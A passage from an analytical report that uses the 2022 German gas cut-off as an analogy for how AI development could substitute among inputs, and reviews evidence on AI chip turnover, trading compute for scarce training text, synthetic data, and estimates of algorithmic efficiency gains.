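The 3 percent fall in the first year implies an elasticity of only −0.04. That fits the near-zero σ Hassler and colleagues found in annual American data, but it is much smaller in magnitude than the short-run elasticity of −0.22. Much of the early response must therefore come from something other than replacing equipment, such as driving less or turning down the heating.

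### The German gas cut-off of 2022

Germany's loss of Russian gas tested how much damage a shortage does before users have time to replace their equipment. In 2021, Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a group of economists published a forecast that a sudden stop in Russian gas imports would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

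*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) uses a simple calculation to explain why the lower forecast was plausible. If gas and other inputs work only in fixed proportions, 20 percent less gas means 20 percent less output. If σ is just 0.05, the same cut in gas reduces output by 2.7 percent.

The CES formula gives this result if gas makes up about 1 percent of costs. At σ = 0.05, ρ is −19, and 0.8 to the power of −19 is about 69. The gas term rises from 0.01 to 0.69, which raises the sum in brackets from 1 to 1.68. Output is that sum to the power of −1/19, or 0.973.

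Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. German GDP still grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

These growth rates cannot be compared directly with the forecasts, because nobody knows how Germany's economy would have done with Russian gas. But a loss of 12 percent would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by around 12 percent, which is absurd. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20 percent, while industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. Moll and colleagues found that shortages at chemical plants had no substantial effect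 on the factories they supply, partly because companies could import the products they needed. Many had feared that these shortages would shut the factories down.

GDP misses some of the cost. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since at least 1950.

Germany also bought more gas from other countries, so its total supply fell by much less than the amount Russia had provided. The months between the invasion and the cut-off helped too, but may not have been essential. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March, storage would still have been about 25 percent full after the winter, compared with the actual 65 percent.

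Policy also mattered. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that forecasts of this kind assume governments let prices and incentives work. Governments do not always do so, as when the United States controlled oil prices in the 1970s.

Hassler and colleagues' best estimate of σ for all fossil energy is 0.0044. At that value, the same calculation gives a loss of 18 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the German experience. Gas is probably easier to replace than energy as a whole, since some factories can burn oil instead or import the products that take the most gas to make.

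For AI, the most important limit on this comparison is that gas is a small share of costs. A little substitution can prevent large output losses only when the scarce input has a small cost share. Compute might make up 60 percent of a laboratory's costs. Losing 20 percent of an input with that share reduces output by 18 percent at σ = 0.05, and still by 13 percent at σ = 0.5.

### The turnover of AI chips

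AI chips turn over much faster than most industrial equipment. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated from chip sales that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). At that rate, chips more than a year old provide at most 30 percent of the total (1/3.3), and less if operators have retired some of them.

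The computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in November 2026, so chips more than a year old provide at most 38 percent of that capacity.

The table uses the turnover formula to compare AI chips with other equipment. The figures for power plants and for a stock of chips that has stopped growing are illustrative assumptions.

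| Equipment | Retired each year | Yearly growth factor | Share of today's equipment after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial equipment | 8% | 1.00 | 92% | 78% | 43% |
| Power plants | 2.5% | 1.03 | 95% | 85% | 58% |
| AI chips, growth since 2022 | 0% | 3.3 | 30% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| AI chips, latest growth | 0% | 2.6 | 38% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| AI chips, no growth | 20% | 1.00 | 80% | 51% | 11% |

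Epoch AI estimates that the Ampere generation's share of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips fell from 86 percent in early 2023 to 21 percent in late 2024. Yet the computing power of the Ampere chips fell by only about 2 percent. Operators had retired hardly any of them, but had added a much larger quantity of newer Hopper chips.

Fast turnover is therefore least dependable when chips themselves are scarce. A power shortage or a rise in memory prices can change which chips developers buy, and the new purchases soon dominate the stock. But if the supply of chips stops growing, the mix changes much more slowly. With a fifth of chips retired each year, the old ones would still make up about half the stock after three years.

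New chips may also be poorly suited to a new shortage at first, because engineers designed them before it began. Díaz and colleagues quote a lead time of one and a half to two years to redesign a single model of heat pump or air conditioner to save energy. New AI chips also take years to design. In the meantime, buyers can only choose among existing designs, for example by buying chips with more memory.

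### What software can change and what has to be built

Software makes chips less rigid than the machines in the putty-clay model. Engineers can rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Chips often sit idle until data arrives, and a better kernel reduces this idle time. Operators can install it on chips they already own.

However, better kernels cannot push a chip beyond its maximum speed. If a program already achieves 40 percent of that speed, they can make it at most 2.5 times as fast, unless engineers also reduce the number of operations it needs.

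Software can also store numbers with fewer digits, but the full benefit depends on the hardware. Nvidia's Ampere chips, for example, have no circuits for calculating with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a compact format that the Hopper generation introduced. An Ampere chip can store numbers in this format and convert them before each calculation, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic.

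Other features are hard or impossible to change once the equipment is installed. Manufacturers package an AI chip's fast memory together with its processor, so an operator cannot add more memory later. A data centre's cooling system limits how much heat each rack of chips can give off, and its electrical equipment limits how much power the building can use. Operators can upgrade both, but this requires construction and often a larger grid connection.

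So far, AI companies have mostly grown by using more power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data centres' power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Computing power per unit of electricity therefore improved by only about a third a year, even though at least two-thirds of the power capacity was new each year.

If OpenAI could get no more power, it could still replace old chips with more efficient ones in the same buildings. It would have a reason to replace them early, because every old chip would take up power that a better one could use. But to keep improving efficiency by a third a year, it would have to replace about two-thirds of its equipment annually. Its computing power would then grow by a third each year instead of quadrupling.

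Expanding chip factories, power plants and grid connections takes longer than filling a data centre with new chips. Chip factories take years to build and equip, and new transmission lines also need permits and land. When these are the bottleneck, buyers who pay more may get a larger share of the existing supply, but total supply will hardly grow until construction is finished.

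## Replacing training data with compute

Construction can't end a shortage of training text, but a developer can use more compute on the text it already has by training a larger model, repeating the text during training, or having a model rewrite it. The best-known estimate of this trade-off, from 2022, makes text look very hard to replace, largely because it assumes that a model trains on each piece of text only once.

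### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Training takes about 6ND operations, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to learn from the error.

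The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier model that had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute on much less text.

If α and β were equal, the last two terms would behave like a CES function of parameters and data with ρ = −α, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, would be 1/(1 + α). With unequal exponents, σ depends on the mix but lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), here between 0.75 and 0.78. Because σ is below 1, parameters and data are gross complements. With a fixed amount of text, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model is.

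Chinchilla shows how quickly the compute needed to replace text rises. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for it, of which 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.16 from its limited text. With half the text, the 0.16 rises to 0.20, so the 0.08 has to fall to 0.05 to keep the total the same, which takes 4.9 times as many parameters. Each parameter processes half as many tokens, so compute rises about 2.5-fold. With a quarter of the text, the shortage of text alone adds almost as much loss as both limits did before. The model would then need about 2,200 times as many parameters and over 500 times the compute. Below about 0.32 trillion tokens, no model is large enough to match Chinchilla's loss.

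These numbers depend heavily on the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data for 240 of the original training runs from a chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants are also rounded, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 noticeably distorts the predictions. The table repeats the example with each set of constants.

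| Constants | σ | Compute with half the text | Compute with a quarter | Least text that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.75–0.78 | 2.5× | about 550× | 0.32 trillion tokens |
| Published, before rounding | 0.75–0.78 | 1.9× | 33× | 0.27 trillion |
| Refitted | 0.73–0.74 | 1.2× | 3.7× | 0.19 trillion |

Although the refitted σ is slightly lower than the published one, replacing text takes far less compute under the refitted constants because they put less weight on text. Limited text accounts for 66 percent of Chinchilla's avoidable loss with the published constants and 48 percent with the refitted ones. The published constants also imply that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 tokens per parameter. It had 20, so by that standard it was short of text even before its data was halved. With the refitted constants, 20 is close to the best ratio, and a modest move away from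 that ratio does little harm.

The refitted constants are more credible because they fit the recovered runs better and their best ratio matches the results of two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. But even these constants imply that no amount of compute could make up for losing seven-eighths of Chinchilla's text.

All three versions assume a single pass over the data. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to that case, although Chinchilla's training included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia.

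### Repeating the text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how quickly text loses its value when a model is trained on it repeatedly. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. One of the largest was trained for four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained with the same compute on a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens. According to the one-pass formula, making up for the same proportional cut in data would take between 3.7 and 550 times the compute.

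Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U · [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))],

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Repetition thus moves the ceiling a long way up but does not remove it.

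Getting the most from a small amount of text takes a lot of compute. With 100 million tokens, the best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the formula for one-pass training gives. This took about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half. Other kinds of data can also help. Adding computer code helped as much as up to doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language alone.

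With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text. The formula for D′ leaves this out, so it overestimates the value of very heavy repetition. The number of useful passes depends on how well the developer can prevent memorisation.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation is any technique that discourages memorisation. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, so the model keeps only what the text reinforces.

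Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Their baseline already repeated the text and used the best model size, but with the usual weight decay. Raising weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level let larger models keep improving. A model with 1.4 billion parameters then matched what the baseline would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

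Kim and colleagues gained more from ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model learns somewhat different things from the same text. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much text. They also project that this multiple would reach 5.17 with an infinite number of infinitely large models.

Training those five models took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would imply for 200 million tokens. Using an ensemble also takes more compute than using one of its members, since every member has to run. Distillation into a single model reduces the compute needed for use. In one test, a single small model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

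On mathematical text, Kim and colleagues' ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on 73 billion, but part of this apparent saving in data came from correcting poor settings. The model with more text used settings from an earlier paper, and Kim and colleagues had found better ones. Changing only how much text the model processed between updates raised its average score with 4 billion training tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

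The same problem affects comparisons between types of model. Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, had seemed much better suited to repeated text than ordinary ones. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this advantage disappeared when both types were trained with strong weight decay. Hiding some of the words during training still helped ordinary models, by about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

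*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates. Small batches make each update noisier, which seems to discourage memorisation. With the best batch size, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 20 passes over its training data instead of 8. Repacking the documents into new sequences on every pass and making two changes to how the model stores words raised this to 32 passes.

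Small batches make training take longer, however, because a model has to make its updates one after another and extra chips can shorten each update only so far. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept a higher loss. Min found that even with a deadline, fewer chips with a smaller batch sometimes did better than more chips with a larger one.

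### Does extra compute ever stop helping?

Several formulas from 2026 include overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated text as fully useful but add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

P · R · N/U,

where P is a constant. Larger models, more repeats and less unique text all make it worse. Strong weight decay cut P by about 70 percent.

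This favours larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues recommended. In one comparison with 500 million unique tokens, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. At the same compute, the larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

The penalty also implies that additional compute can stop being useful. With 100 million unique tokens, the formula gives the lowest loss at around 10^18 to 10^19 operations, and the loss is higher across a wide range of larger budgets.

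*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to fixed settings. Lovelace and colleagues kept weight decay the same at every scale, although larger models and more passes need more of it. When Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings and allowed ensembles, ten times as much compute still lowered the loss slightly, from 3.27 to just under 3.20. Their estimates suggest that adding a second ensemble member is worthwhile only once the compute budget is several thousand times what the 20-token rule implies for the text.

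Ensembles that take less compute to train might lower that threshold. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) builds them from snapshots of a single training run, although snapshots tend to differ less from one another than separately trained models do.

There is also evidence against the Chinchilla formula's use of separate loss terms for model size and text, which implies that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount in small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage hurts larger models more. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of models outside the fitted range better in most tests. A constant σ of about 0.76 is therefore at best a rough description, and is probably too high when a very large model has very little text.

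Even the optimistic studies find a limit to how far compute can replace data. Kim and colleagues project that 200 million tokens with unlimited compute would give a loss of 3.17, while unlimited text would give about 1.9. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, include such a limit in their formula, which predicted the results of larger runs better than rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests. They also use it to divide a budget between text and compute. If text is free, the result is the same as Chinchilla's. As text becomes more expensive, it becomes better to buy less of it and make more passes over it.

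Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than Chinchilla, which was itself a 2022 model.

| Study | Main change | Parameters | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Repetition | 10 million–9 billion | 100 million–178 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Weight decay, ensembles | 150 million–1.4 billion | 200 million–1.6 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | Hidden words | 72 million–1.4 billion | 100–400 million |
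| Min | Batch size, repacking | 153 million–1.5 billion | 0.3–3 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Overfitting penalty | 15 million–2.2 billion | 50 million–6 billion |
| Baron and colleagues | Adjusted settings, ensembles | 30–398 million | 25–400 million |

Kim and colleagues saw no sign that their gains shrink as the text grows from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. A leading laboratory would have to apply the result to thousands of times as much text, and it could not obtain 10,000 times the usual compute at that scale. The finding that four passes are almost as good as fresh text is safer to rely on, because repeating the text needs no extra compute and the finding comes from the largest models in the table.

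### Synthetic data

Synthetic training data is text written by a model. Developers usually produce it by giving a model a real document and asking for another version, such as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. They then train a new model on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites.

Rewriting also takes compute. The rewriter uses about two operations per parameter to read each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, producing a token therefore takes about two-thirds as much compute as training on it.

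A rewrite acts like regularisation because it presents the same content in different words, so a model cannot learn it simply by memorising the original. A rewriter trained on other text can also add knowledge that the originals do not contain. Only the first benefit matters to a developer who has used up all the available text, but most experiments do not separate the two.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens of web text, with repetition and weight decay already tuned. An outside model with 8 billion parameters then wrote 32 versions of each document. Adding these versions to the training data helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and more versions would probably have added little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text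 raised this multiple to 1.64. It rose to 1.80 when the outside model instead inserted explanations of how each part of the original led to the next. These gains added to those from ensembles. However, the outside model had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of its knowledge may have reached the smaller model through the text it wrote.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, came closer to isolating the first benefit. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text, and each rewriter was the same size as the model trained on its rewrites and had learned from the same text. The only outside data was a set of 1,000 rewritten documents used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, training on a mixture of originals and rewrites beat the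 best result from repeating the originals, even after counting the compute used for rewriting. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent with enough compute for three passes over the data to 71 percent with enough for 24.

This is good evidence that a model can get more out of a text by rewriting it than by rereading it. The size of the gain is less certain. The models without rewrites began to overfit after about three passes, whereas Min's tuned model kept improving for 32, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap. Training on the originals alone also gave better results on question answering until the budget exceeded six passes.

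In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of real text and used an outside rewriter. They trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture containing 32 percent rewrites, and its average loss was 7 percent lower than with real text alone. Most of the improvement came from programming code and a few unusual sources, while the rewrites made no meaningful difference on two collections of ordinary web pages. The rewriter had learned from better code than the web text contained, so the improvement looks mainly like a transfer of knowledge from the rewriter to the model.

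Other studies are less favourable. Roberts and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models and got the best results when about 30 percent of the text was rephrased, while rephrased text alone gave worse results than real text. Qin and colleagues (2026) projected that paraphrasing would stop helping in models with more than 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter model is evidence against that projection, but it isn't decisive because the model was not short of real text.

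The main risk is model collapse, in which models get worse by learning the errors and omissions in other models' output. The risk seems greatest when generated text replaces real text. In 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model trained on a mix of real text and text generated by another model of the same size ended up much better than that other model. They credit the real text with preventing collapse. One successful round does not show what would happen if each generation of models learned largely from the one before.

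In pre-pretraining, a model first learns from artificial sequences that don't imitate human text, such as strings in a formal language, and then from real text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this as an alternative to regularisation and ensembles for using the same spare compute. None of these methods can supply facts that are in neither the original text nor the model that rewrites it, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run. Better filtering can make the existing text more useful, but does not add to it.

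### How much public text is left

According to Baron and colleagues, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the largest training sets would match the stock of public human-written text in 2026. The same group had earlier forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Both forecasts describe when developers would run out of text they had not yet trained on, not when progress would end.

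Kim and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used to train a model grows fourfold. If parameters and text should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded, four times the compute requires twice the text. Training on the whole stock four times would then cover about two years of growth in the need for text, and each further doubling of data efficiency would cover about one more year.

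New web text may also be less useful for training than older text, because language models now generate an unknown share of it. Roberts and colleagues used only pages collected before 2023 to limit the amount of model-generated text in their experiments.

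## Replacing training compute with better algorithms and data

A laboratory that is short of chips rather than text can train an equally good model with fewer operations by changing the model's design, the training procedure or the choice of training text. Developers have made large savings this way, but they did so while their compute was growing fast, and some of their methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving would continue if compute stopped growing.

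### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method takes 3 × 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 10^20, the gain is 3.

The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method's performance with C operations. An innovation is scale-independent if f is constant, and one small test is then enough to measure the gain. If f grows with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a small test understates its value in a large run.

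Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares two algorithmic advances that differ in how much their benefit depends on model size. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still widely used. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for small models but became important as models grew.

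Software progress is the combined effect of all such gains over a year, including those from better data. Researchers often multiply the accumulated gain by training compute and call the product effective compute. If a laboratory's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, training with 10^25 operations gives the result that would have taken 3 × 10^25 operations with last year's methods.

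If capability depends only on the product of efficiency and compute, doubling efficiency always makes up for halving compute. In that case, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is exactly 1, and a fixed amount of compute doesn't cap capability. This holds only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale of compute.

### Estimates of software progress

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and concluded that efficiency in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, had roughly tripled each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

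Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of the loss. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute F:

capability = k · ln F + b.

Here k is the rise in capability for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

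On these figures, better algorithms and data would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year even with no growth in training compute. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so more than half of that progress would have continued. But small errors in k change the result a lot. The three Llama generations separately give yearly improvement factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

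In February 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI, including two more from 2025, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and by Scher. Ho's best guess was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Unlike most of the others, this estimate is meant to also cover post-training, the later stages in which models learn to follow instructions and reason through problems.

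| Estimate | Stage of training | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× (three model families) |
| Scher | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The ranges are wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give an implausible 240-million-fold gain in a year.

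The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the estimate is wrong, and Parker Whitfill has calculated that true progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

Some apparent savings in training compute depend on compute already spent on another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but only because somebody had already trained the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not help a laboratory short of compute to train a model better than any that exists.

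Analysts can also count the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, suggests that part of this is really growth in compute. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their maximum speed, adding more chips causes delays that cut this to 40 percent, and engineers then restore it to 60 percent. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from software, but anyone who measured its compute by counting chips would already have included that gain.

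These problems make any particular figure doubtful, but a severalfold gain each year is plausible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold gain each year.

### Small gains in small models

If training efficiency improved tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the historical gains came from by testing the innovations directly.

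They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a modern model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The newer way of representing word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving normalization earlier in each layer reduced it by a factor of 1.87, while changing the form of normalization reduced it by only 1.09. A better rule for updating the parameters reduced it by 1.67. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates during training, made less than 5 percent difference.

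The changes produced smaller gains together than their separate effects implied. If those effects multiplied, four changes made after 2017 would have given a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. For all the changes since 2012, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in the Model T. Likewise, removing one component from a modern model may do more damage than the component's own contribution would suggest.

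The ablations left out three innovations that are hard to test in small models. Estimates from other studies suggest gains of about 2x from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), up to 3x from better data, and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total gain in small models is about 76x. The 2024 study's figure is 22,000x, about 290 times as large.

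### The growing advantage of the Transformer

Scale dependence could explain the gap. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The Transformer, introduced that year, compares the words in a passage with one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and fitted the loss with

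L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by 14 percent in an LSTM and by 19 percent in a Transformer.

This small difference has a large effect as runs grow. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Transformers with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as modern ones, so the later improvements gave about the same advantage at every scale in the experiment.

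Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The 2022 correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, training smaller models on more text, contributes another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total and the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72 percent.

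This still leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the 2024 estimate. Better data, many small innovations that nobody has tested, or errors in either figure could explain it.

The main weakness is that the estimate extrapolates to a target more than 10,000 times as large as the largest experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860. Researchers have also put far more work into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

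The figure of 3.7 for the 2022 correction comes from a calculation with the published Chinchilla constants, not from training runs. It assumes that developers had been following the earlier advice to favour larger models. For many models, nobody outside the companies knows whether that is true.

Some evidence supports the Transformer's advantage at intermediate scales. The fitted curves give a gain of 77 at 2017 compute levels, compared with estimates of 60 in the 2024 study and 20 to 50 in another. The two scale-dependent changes also remain the largest part of the total in all the sensitivity tests. The finding that a few changes produced most of the measured gain is therefore much more certain than the estimate of 3,360 for its size.

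Scale dependence also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at the assumed factor of 2. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

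### Better data or better models

Better data may also explain part of the gain that algorithms do not. Developers once did little to select the web pages they trained on. They now filter pages, choose the mix of sources and add synthetic text aimed at particular skills. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

An experiment from September 2026 compared the effects of data and model design. The researchers chose one public training recipe (the model's design and training settings) and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

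The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Across all 49 combinations, adding separate effects for the recipe and the data explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. As in the ablations, however, the separate compute savings overstate the combined savings. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold.

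The test favours certain data. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the plain web pages from 2019, probably because such material helps little with simple questions in ordinary English. A programming test could have produced a very different ranking. The researchers trained each combination in the grid only once and tuned few settings besides the learning rate.

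The results may also not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre pages. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text more times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, filtering is most useful to developers with little compute, unlike the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

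The experiment also didn't measure everything that model designers achieved. Many of their improvements prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which makes more compute usable but produces little measurable saving in a small run. For data, the experiment mainly compared different selections from the web and left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts.

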